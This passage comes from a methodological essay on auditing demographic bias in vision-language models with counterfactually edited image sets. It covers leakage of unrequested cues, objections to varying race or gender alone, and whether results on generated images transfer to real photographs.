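Part of the gap between men and women probably comes from the list of features, because two of the eight are beards and moustaches, which most women don't have. Gemini also recorded about one feature in five differently from human annotators. A mistake looks like an overedit only if Gemini doesn't make it both before and after the edit. Gemini was particularly bad at hair type, usually choosing "straight" or "curly" where people chose neither, as with a buzz cut. If dark-skinned men in the photographs have very short hair more often, some of their overedits may be mistakes about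 hair type.

### The effect on edits to gender or age

Neither study asked an editor to change anyone's gender, so they do not show how much such an edit changes skin tone. In a hypothetical test with the same lightening rates as in these studies, a researcher compares original photographs of men with versions edited to show women. The editor lightens the skin by one shade in 75% of the Black portraits and 44% of the White ones. The model recommends $2,000 less for a woman of either race but adds $1,000 for each lighter shade.

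| | Response to gender | Leakage from lighter skin | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black portraits | −$2,000 | +$750 | −$1,250 |
| White portraits | −$2,000 | +$440 | −$1,560 |

The gender gap looks too small in both groups, and it looks $310 smaller for Black people, although the model treats women of both races the same way. Editing both the male and female versions, as in FOCUS and GenSynth, removes this problem if the editor lightens them equally. The problem may remain if the editor has learned to associate women with paler skin or make-up.

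An edit meant only to make a person look older could lighten their skin as well as add wrinkles. Edits meant to change something else may also alter apparent age. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, AI judges gave FLUX.2-dev's edits an average age score of 2.89 and people gave them 2.99, where 3 means no change. One of the instructions asked for thirty years of ageing, so if that instruction usually worked, the others must have made people look slightly younger on average.

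### Two tests of leakage in FOCUS

Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to label every face in FOCUS as smiling, neutral or serious. They compared each image's label with the most common label among the ten versions of the same photograph. The two differed in 12.1% of images, and most of these images came from a small share of the photographs.

This figure, about 58 of the 480 images, only loosely limits how large the leakage could be. If all 58 were women smiling where everyone else was neutral, women would smile 24 percentage points more often than men, but if the changes were spread evenly, there would be no difference. Chen and colleagues do not give the rate for each group, and the three labels are too coarse to separate a faint smile from a grin.

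They also removed the images in which the expression had changed and recalculated which people the models preferred to approach. The new win rates correlated strongly with the old ones (0.94) and differed from them by 6.9 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that obvious changes of expression did not cause the overall pattern, although individual comparisons between groups could still be off by several points.

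The other test concerned the mismatch between an edited face and the original body. Chen and colleagues split the images by whether the edited gender matched that of the person in the original photograph. On the salary-bracket question, the average salary for men was 11.2% higher than for women in the matched images, 14.8% higher in the swapped ones, and 12.9% higher overall. Chen and colleagues conclude that mismatched bodies are not the main cause of the gap, because it remains when face and body match.

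But the matched images do not form within-set pairs. They compare male faces in photographs of men with female faces in photographs of women, so clothes, pose and setting can all differ again. Let τ be the effect of a male face instead of a female one, and let b be the effect of everything else in a photograph that originally showed a man instead of a woman. If the two simply add up, then

matched gap = τ + b = 0.112

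swapped gap = τ − b = 0.148.

Solving these equations gives τ = 0.130, almost the same as the gap over all the images, and b = −0.018. The face therefore seems to account for the gap, and the photographs of women seem to look very slightly better paid. The difference between 0.112 and 0.148 may also be due to chance, because there are only 48 original photographs.

If a mismatch between face and body lowered salary estimates equally for male and female faces, it would not show up in the swapped gap, because the reductions would cancel out. If a woman's face on a man's body lowered the estimate more than a man's face on a woman's body did, the swapped gap would grow, and this calculation would wrongly count the increase as an effect of the photographs.

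### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to measure the leaked cues and publish the average change in each one for every group. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) uses classifiers to look for items such as suits, dresses and ties in pictures from prompts like "A woman riding a bike" and "A man riding a bike". The method of Nair and colleagues is also easy to adapt. A table would count each unrequested change, such as added earrings, for each requested group. Both methods miss any cue that is not on the list. When Nair and colleagues asked for a "toothbrush mustache", one image editor produced a toothbrush, which their eight features could not record. The ratings may also be biased if people or models see the same expression as a smile on one face and as neutral on another.

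Once a researcher has measured a cue, regression can adjust for it. Suppose that the woman smiles more than the man in two of four scenes:

| Scene | Change in smiling | Within-set difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.02 |
| Office | 0 | 0.04 |
| Park | 1 | 0.10 |
| Shop | 1 | 0.12 |

The average difference is 0.07. It is 0.03 in the scenes without a change in smiling and 0.11 in the others, so the regression estimates that a smile adds 0.08 and gives an adjusted difference of 0.03. The adjustment works only if some scenes have little or no leakage. If the generator had made the woman smile every time, the regression could not separate the effect of her smile from the effect of her gender. Errors in measuring the smile also tend to make its estimated effect too small, so some of the leakage remains after the adjustment. Discarding the affected scenes, as Chen and colleagues did for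 expression, avoids having to estimate the smile's effect, but it leaves fewer scenes, and those may be unusual.

A stronger design varies the cue on purpose, so that each group appears both smiling and not smiling in every scene. The researcher can then compare people with the same expression and check whether smiling has a different effect on different groups. The cost rises quickly. Five cues with two settings each give 32 combinations, so ten demographic groups would need 320 versions of each photograph instead of ten. The editor may also draw a broader smile on one group than another. A cheaper option is to name the same clothes in every prompt, as *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* does with a woman and a man "in boots", though the style of the boots can still differ. (Whether hair and dress are leaked cues at all, or part of what makes someone look like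 a woman or a man, is a separate question.)

Telling the editor more precisely what to preserve also helps. Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin tone, face and hair to each instruction for FLUX.2-dev. They report that the race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian ones and 0.06 for White ones. These reductions are too large to be plain averages, because the original average score was 1.62 and the lowest possible score is 1. The average could fall by at most 0.62, but the reported reductions average 0.87 across the seven races. Human ratings also showed less race change, so the direction of the effect is probably right. However, the longer prompts lowered the editor's score for making the requested edit by 0.43 points out of 5.

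Editing in both directions means turning photographs of men into women and photographs of women into men, then averaging the results. It removes any effect that comes from editing as such. Let e be the effect of an edit on the model's output, whatever the target gender, and let s be the effect of a smile that the editor gives to women and takes away from men. The differences between women and men are

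man edited into woman: τ + s + e

woman edited into man: τ + s − e

and their average is τ + s. The trace of editing has gone, but the stereotype remains, because it favours the same group in both directions. This is why GenderBias-VL's mix of male and female starting pictures solves only part of the problem.

A researcher can test an image editor by having it change a man in a photograph into a woman and then back into a man. If the final image has a smile or lighter skin that the original lacked, the editor has changed something besides gender. The editor could also add a smile to the woman and remove it when changing her back, so the researcher needs to check the intermediate image too. Nair and colleagues found that image quality got worse with each successive edit, so it is better to make each version directly from the original photograph.

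Repeating the test with a second editor can expose leakage that nobody thought to measure, because two editors are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues re-edited 12 of their photographs with OpenAI's GPT-5 Image and asked three models the salary question again. GPT-5's gender gap went in the same direction with both editors for every occupation, but Gemini's and Qwen's did for only half. With two photographs per occupation, chance could reverse many of the smaller gaps. Agreement between editors would not rule out leakage, because editors trained on similar pictures may have learned the same stereotypes.

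## What it means to change only race or gender

Treating a smile or a cardigan as leakage assumes that a correct version of the picture exists, in which only the person's gender has changed. Some legal scholars and philosophers reject this assumption, arguing that race and gender are not single features that can vary while the rest of a person stays the same. They mostly have in mind experiments on human decision-makers, such as employers reading résumés, but the argument applies to pictures too.

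### The objection

In the standard account of experiments, the effect of a treatment is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it, everything else being equal. Statisticians long doubted that race could be a treatment, because an experimenter can't change a person's race, and someone who had been of another race since birth would probably have had different schools, jobs and neighbours. In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed getting around this by treating the decision-maker as the subject of the experiment and varying the race that the decision-maker perceives.

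Counterfactual sets suit this proposal almost perfectly. The model is the subject and the picture is the treatment. A researcher can run the model from the same starting state on both versions of a picture, whereas an employer who reads two versions of a résumé can't forget the first before reading the second. A person invented by an image generator also has no life history that would have to change along with their race or gender.

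The objection that remains is about the idea itself, not the practical difficulties. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, names it after a comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and a shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper. Applied to pictures, the argument has four steps:

1. To measure the effect of race alone, the two versions must be the same in every relevant respect except race.
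2. Race is not a physical trait like freckles. It is a system of social meanings that slavery, segregation and immigration law attached to certain physical signs.
3. Those meanings change how a viewer interprets everything else about the person.
4. Two versions that differ only in the face therefore do not convey the same things about the person, and no edit can vary race alone.

Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the third step with a high school diploma. Because many American cities have segregated schools of unequal quality, an employer may value the same diploma less on a Black applicant's résumé. Similarly, people may see the same hoodie in a picture as sportswear or as a threat, depending on who wears it.

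*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a similar case about sex. Its example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into, and it vanished within departments. A common causal analysis splits the effect of sex into an indirect part, which runs through the choice of department, and a direct part, which remains when the analyst holds the department constant. This split requires the causes to be modular, meaning that one can change without altering the others.

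Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so a world without it would have a different category of sex. They compare this with Catholicism, where going to Mass on Sunday is part of what the religion is, rather than a cause or effect of it. If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something different.

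The argument depends mostly on its second step. A researcher who rejected that step and treated race, for the purposes of the experiment, as just a set of looks would find it hard to explain why a bias against these looks matters more than a bias against attached earlobes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use earlobes as an example of a trait with no social meaning. An admissions officer who rejected people for their earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but few people would worry about this as they do about racism.

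The third step weakens a bias test less than it seems to. If a model treats a hoodie as threatening only when a Black man wears it, that is the kind of bias the researcher hopes to catch. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that experiments with matched candidates can provide evidence of discrimination. She argues that this evidence rests on a moral judgement that people with these credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race, not on having isolated a pure effect of race. Researchers can still measure the within-set difference, but if the objection holds, they cannot call it the effect of race alone.

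### Varying one cue at a time

The best reply is to stop claiming to vary the whole category. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which a researcher can vary separately. One of the two designs they describe measures the response to a racial cue, as most counterfactual sets do. The other varies an element within a single group, for example by comparing lighter- and darker-skinned versions of the same Black woman.

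*Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), advises choosing an element of race that matters for the research question and can be manipulated. Surnames are one option, since about 90% of people called Washington are Black and 98% of people called Yoder are white. The slides call this approach a "partial solution", which seems right. A study of FOCUS that followed it would report the effect on a salary of giving the person in a photograph the skin and facial features that Gemini draws for "Black" instead of those it draws for "White", rather than the effect of race.

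Kohler-Hausmann replies that the elements that make up a category such as race are not independent. If a category gets its meaning from how its elements fit together, changing one may change what the others do. This is a good argument against measuring the elements one by one and adding up the results, but a weaker one against measuring a single element in a stated context. An experiment that varies two elements together can show how much the effect of each depends on the other.

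Another weakness of the bundle reply is that researchers are not interested in skin tone for its own sake. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, offers a way to connect the cue to the category. Putting different names on identical résumés tests for racial discrimination, rather than discrimination against names, because employers treat the name as a signal of race. Weinberger argues that whether something counts as such a signal depends partly on sociology and on moral views about discrimination, but that once a researcher has defended the choice, the comparison works as an ordinary causal test.

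For a model, an experiment can provide part of that defence. If a face affects a model's output because it signals gender, then a different signal of gender should have a similar effect. GenderBias-VL changed the person's gender in the picture and, separately, changed only the word for it, and found similar biases across occupations. Hair length or jaw shape could not explain the result with words, so the models were probably responding in large part to gender as a category.

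None of this settles whether race itself is a cause. *Causal agnosticism about race* argues that it is reasonable to withhold judgement, because race often violates the conditions for inferring causation. Researchers can leave the question open and still report how a model responds to a stated cue.

### Should the woman keep the man's haircut and suit?

Suppose that a photograph shows a man with short hair in a dark suit, and a researcher wants a version with a woman. If she keeps his haircut and suit, the model receives a picture of a woman in somewhat unusual dress. If she gets long hair and a skirt suit, the picture contains several new cues. (The same problem arises with race, for instance over whether a Black woman's version of a photograph should keep a white woman's straight hair.)

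Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, give a rule for deciding which features to change. Features that are part of the treatment should vary between the versions, while features that merely confound it should stay fixed. Deciding which kind of feature a haircut is requires a theory of what people perceive when they perceive gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers on race rarely state or defend a theory of this kind.

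An example with invented salary estimates shows what difference the choice makes. It also includes the fourth combination, a man with the woman's hair and clothes.

| | Short hair and man's suit | Long hair and skirt suit |
|---|---|---|
| Man's face | $100,000 | $88,000 |
| Woman's face | $95,000 | $92,000 |

Changing only the face in the original photograph lowers the estimate by $5,000, and then changing the hair and clothes lowers it by another $3,000, for a total of $8,000. If the researcher changes the hair and clothes first, the estimate falls by $12,000, and changing the face to a woman's then raises it by $4,000. The total is the same, but the effect of the face depends on the order of the changes. There is therefore no single answer to how much of the total is due to the face, which is Kohler-Hausmann's point about the sticks.

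One reading of the table is that the model subtracts $500 for a woman's face, $7,500 for feminine hair and clothes, and $4,500 for any mismatch between the two. On that reading, most of the $5,000 difference in the face-only comparison is a penalty for dressing against convention. Kohler-Hausmann discusses a similar case where a man and a woman apply for jobs in identical skirts. If the man gets fewer offers, the identical clothes aren't enough to tell us whether this is sex discrimination, because a skirt means something different on him. A model that gave lower estimates for such mismatches would have a fault, and arguably a gender bias, but a different one from associating women with lower pay.

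Each design therefore supports a different claim:

- Changing only the face shows how the model responds to a woman's face on someone with a man's haircut and clothes. It says little about how the model treats women who dress conventionally.
- Changing the whole person shows how the model treats a conventional-looking woman compared with a conventional-looking man. This is closer to what real applicants would experience, but it includes any response to the clothes, and the image generator's idea of what women wear.
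- Making all four versions supports both claims and shows whether the face matters more in one outfit than in the other. It doubles the number of images.

FOCUS mostly follows the first design, but some of its original photographs show women, so men's faces also appear with women's clothes. If the photographs were split evenly between the table's two columns, the average difference for a woman's face would be only −$500, and the model would look almost fair. But in the real results, men's faces received higher salaries on average whether or not the face matched the body.

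In FOCUS, Chen and colleagues also control hair less strictly than clothes, letting the editing software adjust it to suit the new face. The software, rather than a rule the researchers chose, therefore determines how much of the hairstyle counts as part of gender, and this varies from photograph to photograph. Occupations with a uniform, such as scrubs or a chef's jacket, avoid much of the difficulty over clothes but not over hair.

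### The categories in the labels

Even a well-defined edit needs a list of groups, and these lists range from two race labels in PAIRS to seven in GeoBiaset. Howard and colleagues took the six race labels in SocialCounterfactuals from earlier work and acknowledge that these do not represent every race. SocialCounterfactuals separates "Indian" from "Asian", while FOCUS has only "Asian", so a result for Asian people in one set may not apply to the other.

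A single label also covers people who look very different. Hausladen and colleagues note that finer labels could separate Mediterranean from Scandinavian faces, which CausalFace groups together as White. Such differences in appearance can matter more than the label. Wasow and Sen's slides cite research that found skin tone explained more of the economic variation in Haiti than racial categories did, though the categories played a larger role in Guatemala.

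In most sets, each group has only one face in each scene, so a difference in the model's responses to one scene may be due to that particular face rather than to race or gender. Averaging over scenes helps if the faces vary, but not if the generator draws much the same Black woman every time. Several deliberately varied faces for each group would be a better sample.

The images in all of these sets show only people meant to look male or female, although Howard and colleagues write that gender is fluid and that a binary scheme can lead to misjudgements. The sets therefore can't show how a model treats someone who looks like neither, and such people may well be treated worst.

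Androgynous versions of the same photographs would fill part of this gap and help to interpret the other results. Suppose a researcher makes a series of faces that changes gradually from male to female. If a model's salary estimate falls steadily along the series, the model is probably responding to individual features. If the estimate drops suddenly when the model starts classifying the person as a woman, the model is probably responding to the category. Comparing only the first and last faces cannot distinguish these two cases.

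"Latino" and "Middle Eastern" raise a further difficulty because they describe where people or their families come from, and people from either region can look very different from one another. Kohler-Hausmann opens her article with a 2015 case in which a federal judge in North Carolina rejected a study where two observers sat in parked cars and counted the traffic violators who "looked" Hispanic. The judge objected that the observers had used no stated standard and that the study depended entirely on their personal views of who was Hispanic.

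Image sets have the same problem, and the judges of their labels, such as GPT-4o for FOCUS, are not obviously better at avoiding it. When Gemini draws a "Latino" man and GPT-4o labels him Latino, this shows that the two models associate a similar appearance with the label. Many real Latino men do not look like that, and the results may not apply to them.

Blind ratings by people from several countries and backgrounds would be a better check, especially if researchers published all the answers. A face that every rater calls Latino is a stronger cue than one that some call Latino and others white. Researchers could then see whether the model responds more strongly when more raters agree.

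A religion has no particular look. Howard and colleagues discarded the images in which Stable Diffusion mainly used race to tell religions apart. If they had kept them, a test for religious bias would largely have measured racial bias. The mistake was easy to spot because everyone knows that religion doesn't determine a person's facial features. It is harder to spot with "Latino", where the generator also has to choose a particular look, but the result seems plausible.

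## Whether results on generated images hold for real photographs

Image generators and editors leave traces that real photographs lack, even in a face that everyone would label as intended. These traces, called generator artifacts, include unnaturally smooth skin, garbled lettering on a name badge, and faint pixel patterns that people can't see.

Artifacts in generated images may have no effect on a vision-language model's output, the same effect for every group, or a stronger effect for some groups than for others. Even if they have no effect, a bias found on generated images may not appear on photographs, because photographs show different people in different places.

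### When an artifact cancels out

An artifact that is the same in every version of a picture cancels out of the within-set difference, as the scene does, but only if it affects the model's output equally for every group. Let τ be the model's response to a woman instead of a man in unedited photographs, α the effect of editing on a picture of a man, and γ the additional effect of editing on a picture of a woman. Then

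edited woman − edited man = τ + γ

edited woman − photographed man = τ + α + γ.

The table gives invented salary estimates with τ = −$2,000, α = −$3,000 and γ = −$1,500.

| | Photograph | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Man | $80,000 | $77,000 |
| Woman | $78,000 | $73,500 |

Comparing the two edited versions gives a gap of $3,500, which would be the correct $2,000 if γ were zero. Comparing the edited woman with the original photograph of the man gives a gap of $6,500, which would still be $5,000 if γ were zero. FOCUS and GenSynth avoid this larger error by comparing only edited versions.

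γ could realistically differ from zero. Smoother skin in generated images might make women, but not men, look younger to a model. A model might also detect that an image is fake and refuse to judge anyone in it. Its within-set difference would then be zero, even if it treats men and women differently in real photographs.

Some versions may also contain more editing artifacts than others, because turning a white man into a Black woman probably takes more editing than turning him into a slightly different white man. Many of the 48 original photographs in FOCUS should have an edited version with the same perceived race and gender. Comparing these pairs would directly estimate the effect of editing itself, but Chen and colleagues left the originals out of the set.

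In CausalFace, changing a person's smile also slightly changed the image's brightness, an unwanted effect of the generator. Hausladen and colleagues rescaled the brightness and found only minor changes in CLIP's match scores. They did not correct the backgrounds, which are lightest behind Asian faces and darkest behind white ones.

### CausalFace against two collections of photographs

Hausladen and colleagues also compared CausalFace with 38,744 photographs from FairFace and 14,630 from UTKFace, using adults labelled Asian, Black or white. The table shows skew and MaxSkew for the top 1,000 search results for traits, and average match scores for positive traits such as "friendly".

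| Measure | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew, Asian faces | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Skew, Black faces | −0.98 | −1.44 | −0.53 |
| Skew, white faces | −0.63 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| MaxSkew, race | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| MaxSkew, gender | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Match score, Asian faces | 0.241 | 0.234 | 0.227 |
| Match score, Black faces | 0.232 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Match score, white faces | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.223 |

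Hausladen and colleagues conclude that CausalFace does not differ much from the two photo collections. All three over-represent Asian faces and under-represent Black ones, but white faces have roughly half their desired share in CausalFace and all of it in the FairFace photographs. On both MaxSkew measures, the two photo collections differ more from each other than CausalFace does from FairFace, so there is no single real-world value for a generated set to match.

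In every group, match scores are higher for the generated faces in CausalFace than for the real photographs in UTKFace. For white faces, the difference between the two collections is 0.013, larger than the difference of about 0.009 between Asian and Black faces within CausalFace. A search over both collections would therefore tend to rank the generated faces first. The higher scores could come from generation artifacts, but they could also come from lighting and pose, because most CausalFace images show evenly lit faces looking straight at the camera.

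More detailed patterns did not carry over to the photographs. In CausalFace, CLIP's agency scores formed fairly distinct clusters for the six combinations of race and gender, but in the photographs these clusters overlapped. Black women's competence scores also fell with age in CausalFace, and their warmth scores dipped in middle age, but neither pattern was clear in FairFace or UTKFace.

Hausladen and colleagues think that uncontrolled lighting, pose and expression hid these patterns in the photographs. But Black faces had a skew of −1.44 in FairFace, which means they had less than a quarter of their desired share. This is worse than in CausalFace, so Hausladen and colleagues go too far when they write that demographic biases are no longer apparent in the photographs.

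The generator could also have created the age trends, which would explain why they are missing from the real photographs. CausalFace ages the same 100 artificial people per group, so anything the generator adds along with wrinkles will appear as a smooth trend. In a large collection of photographs, only consistent differences between age groups, such as older women smiling more, would be likely to hide a real trend. Repeating the analysis with only evenly lit photographs of people facing the camera with a neutral expression could help decide between these explanations. If the trends then appeared, uncontrolled differences had probably hidden them; otherwise, the generator would be the more likely cause.

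### Training on generated images

Training a model on generated images and then testing it on photographs gives another kind of evidence. Howard and colleagues did this with CLIP, using the generated images in SocialCounterfactuals. The model's MaxSkew fell from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender, which has 690 photographs of people in 23 occupational settings, and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA, which has 4,934 photographs of 24 kinds of scene. If the desired split on VisoGender was even, the favoured gender's share of the top results fell from about 65% to 62%.

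These are reductions of 19% and 12% (Howard and colleagues give 15% for the first). The training also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, from 59.3% to 55.4%. The loss of accuracy alone could have lowered the skew by making the rankings more random. Training another copy of CLIP on the same number of images, but with only one demographic version of each scene, would show whether the matched versions reduced the skew.

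Even with that control, the experiment would show only that training on generated images affects how CLIP ranks photographs, not that a bias measured on generated images has the same size, or even the same direction, on photographs.

CLIP's higher MaxSkew on SocialCounterfactuals than on the photo collections does not show that generated images are better at exposing bias. Howard and colleagues also argue that the dataset reveals much more skew because CLIP scores about 1 on it, but a random ranking scores about the same on its 12 race and gender groups, and scores for different numbers of groups are not comparable.

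The comparison of image quality has a similar problem. It used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of a collection's image features with those of a reference collection, with a lower distance meaning a closer match. Measured against ImageNet, the distance was 107 for the generated images in SocialCounterfactuals, 116 for the photographs in PATA and 130 for those in VisoGender. Generated images cannot look more like photographs than photographs do, so these differences must reflect something other than realism. The distance also depends on the variety of subjects, and small samples inflate it. The largest collection had the lowest distance and the smallest had the highest, as the effect of sample size would predict.

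### Transferring a direction in hidden states

Ratzlaff and colleagues used SocialCounterfactuals to find a direction in LLaVA's hidden states whose removal makes the model mention race less often. They then removed the same direction while LLaVA described COCO photographs. The table gives the estimated reduction in mentions of race.

| Method of counting | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 65.3% | 55.8% to 74.9% |
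| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 49.6% to 64.2% |
| Automatic counts corrected with human labels | 61.8% | 32.4% to 91.2% |

The third method is the most trustworthy because it allows for errors in the automatic counts, but it is the least precise. All three intervals exclude zero, so the effect transfers to real photographs. GPT-4o rated 64.3% of the altered model's descriptions as matching the photographs, compared with 64.5% before the alteration, so the drop in mentions did not come from generally worse descriptions.

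The result also partly addresses a weakness in how Ratzlaff and colleagues found the direction. They compared generated portraits with ordinary pictures, so part of the direction could represent the difference between generated and real images. If it represented only that difference, removing it would probably not have reduced mentions of race in descriptions of real photographs. But unequal treatment of people may not transfer from generated images to real photographs in the same way as mentions of race.

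### What the LALS correlations measure

Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated their test of gender associations on photographs of construction workers and nurses whose gender was not visible. They calculated LALS, their score for male and female associations, at several layers of Qwen2-VL. They report that the scores for real and generated images had a correlation of 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, and conclude that image generation did not produce the pattern.

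The correlations compare the shapes of two curves of average scores across layers, each based on 10 images, rather than scores for individual images. The published p-values (0.006 and 0.122) are what one would expect from a test on seven points, one per layer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the weaker result for nurses to having only 10 images, but more images would make the curves less noisy without adding points to the test. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar scores, so the seven points provide less evidence than seven independent ones would.

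Two curves can be highly correlated even if they lean towards different genders. Suppose the scores at three layers are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 on generated images, and −0.4, −0.1 and −0.3 on photographs. The correlation is 1, although the first curve leans female throughout and the second leans male. The average difference between the curves would be a more useful number to publish alongside the correlation.

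The choice of occupations also limits the test. The study's most surprising claim is that female associations weaken in the late layers. Construction workers have no female association to begin with, so only the photographs of nurses can test this claim, and some of those show doctors in scrubs. Florists and hairdressers would have been better choices because their scores fell most sharply on generated images.

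### FOCUS and ordinary photographs

Chen and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, an earlier benchmark of uncontrolled photographs. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much each group's answers differed from the overall distribution. The values below are on the enlarged scale they use for this comparison.

| Group | Salary, VisBias | Salary, FOCUS | Education, VisBias | Education, FOCUS |
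|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The divergence on salary is larger in VisBias than in FOCUS for every group. The divergence on education is larger in VisBias for both genders and for white and Asian people, but larger in FOCUS for the other three racial groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that the context in real photographs can amplify or reshape differences between groups.

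That is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of context, because the two sets show different people in different scenes. FOCUS changes only faces, while people in separate photographs also differ in build, hair and clothes. A model could therefore produce larger divergences on VisBias even if it responded to people in the same way in both sets.

Chance may contribute too, because halving the number of images in a group roughly doubles the part of its divergence due to chance. The unequal values for women and men in VisBias suggest that the groups differ in size, since two equally large groups would diverge about equally from the overall distribution. In FOCUS, all the groups share the same 48 photographs, so no group can have more of the expensive-looking offices by chance.

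A better comparison would start with the VisBias photographs and edit the face in each one to show every demographic group. Scene differences would contribute less to the gap between results on the original and edited photographs, although editing artifacts could still affect it.

### Another editor, mirroring and cropping

Chen and colleagues ran three other checks on FOCUS, but none compares edited images with real ones. The first repeated the edits of 12 photographs with GPT-5 Image. On the salary and education questions, the gaps between groups had the same direction with both editors in 50% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the question and whether the gap was for race or gender. The unweighted average was 72%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

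They describe the divergences as comparatively stable because the average change was no more than 0.074. But when they repeated the salary question on all 480 images, the divergence itself was only 0.017 for race and 0.006 for gender. With 20 images per occupation from each editor, chance could easily produce changes of 0.074, so this check is too small to show that the editors give equivalent results. Both editors could also leave artifacts that affect the model's answers.

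Chen and colleagues found that mirroring the images left the model's answer unchanged for 91.2% of images on education and 81.8% on salary, with no significant change in the group divergences. They write that they mirrored every image, but the published confidence intervals fit a sample of about 80, which makes the test weak. Mirroring also keeps every artifact and only moves it to the other side of the image. The salary result is still useful as a measure of noise, because the model changed its answer for nearly one image in five when nothing about the person had changed.

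Cropping the images comes closer to testing whether unwanted edits affect the results. Chen and colleagues cropped the images in two steps to a close-up of the face, which removed most of the background, where the editor may have made small changes. Many individual answers changed, as did the size of the racial salary gaps, but the gaps kept their direction, so small background changes probably do not explain it. Cropping cannot rule out an effect from artifacts in the face, because they remain in every crop.

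### Generated examples before a real photograph

Xiang and colleagues tested whether generated images affect how a model captions a separate, real photograph. They first gave models several captioned example images, all of men or all of women. The examples were real photographs in one condition and, in the others, images that FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5 had generated from the same captions.

Most models mentioned gender less often when given generated examples, so Xiang and colleagues compared error rates for men and women only in captions that did mention it. The gap between the two rates shrank in 24 of 32 comparisons, grew in six and stayed the same in two. The comparisons covered four models, two generators, and sets of four or eight examples, all of men or all of women. The largest reduction was 0.90 percentage points, from 2.53 to 1.63, for Phi-3.5-vision after eight examples of women.

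Most of the changes were much smaller. When Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with different real examples of men, Phi-3.5-vision's gap over all its captions had a standard deviation of about one point, so most of the individual changes could be chance variation. The 32 comparisons also reuse the same models and photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent comparisons would be.

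The experiment suggests that replacing photographs with generated images can change a model's behaviour, but it does not show that artifacts are responsible. A generator prompted with "a man riding a bicycle" must add a street, weather and clothes, so the generated picture has different content from the original. To isolate the effect of artifacts, researchers could pass each real photograph through an image editor with an instruction to change nothing.

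### A design that would settle transfer

The missing evidence is a set of real photographs in which only the person changes. Researchers are unlikely to find one in existing collections, but they could make one by photographing actors from each demographic group in the same place, with the same clothes, pose, camera and lighting. They would then edit each photograph to produce a version for every group, including the actor's own.

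| Comparison in the same scene | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Photographed woman − photographed man | R, the gender difference on photographs |
| Edited woman − edited man, from the same original | E, the gender difference on edited images |
| Edit to the actor's own group − original photograph | The effect of editing alone |

If editing alone has a similar effect on photographs of men and of women, artifacts are unlikely to distort E much. If editing lowers the women's salary estimates more, its effect on the model differs by group. Whether the bias transfers to real photographs depends on the average of E − R.

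To show that E and R are close enough, researchers should decide in advance how large a difference they can tolerate, such as 0.02 in the probability of a "yes", and require the whole 95% confidence interval for E − R to lie within that limit. A non-significant difference would not be enough, because a small study would nearly always produce one. If E − R has a standard deviation of 0.10 across scenes, the interval for n scenes extends 1.96 × 0.10 / √n on either side of the average. Keeping it within the 0.02 limit would take about 96 scenes if the measured average were exactly zero, and more in practice.

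Each group also needs many actors, so that R does not depend on how the model responds to one or two people. The editor should change the whole person but not the clothes. If it changed only the face, E would leave out the model's response to build and hair, so a gap between E and R might not come from artifacts.

The researchers could add fully generated versions of the same scenes to test sets like SocialCounterfactuals. They should keep the photographs private so that no model trains on them. The results would apply only to the editors and models tested. However, edits to the actor's own group are easy to make, and researchers could repeat that part with any photographs whenever a new editor or model appears.
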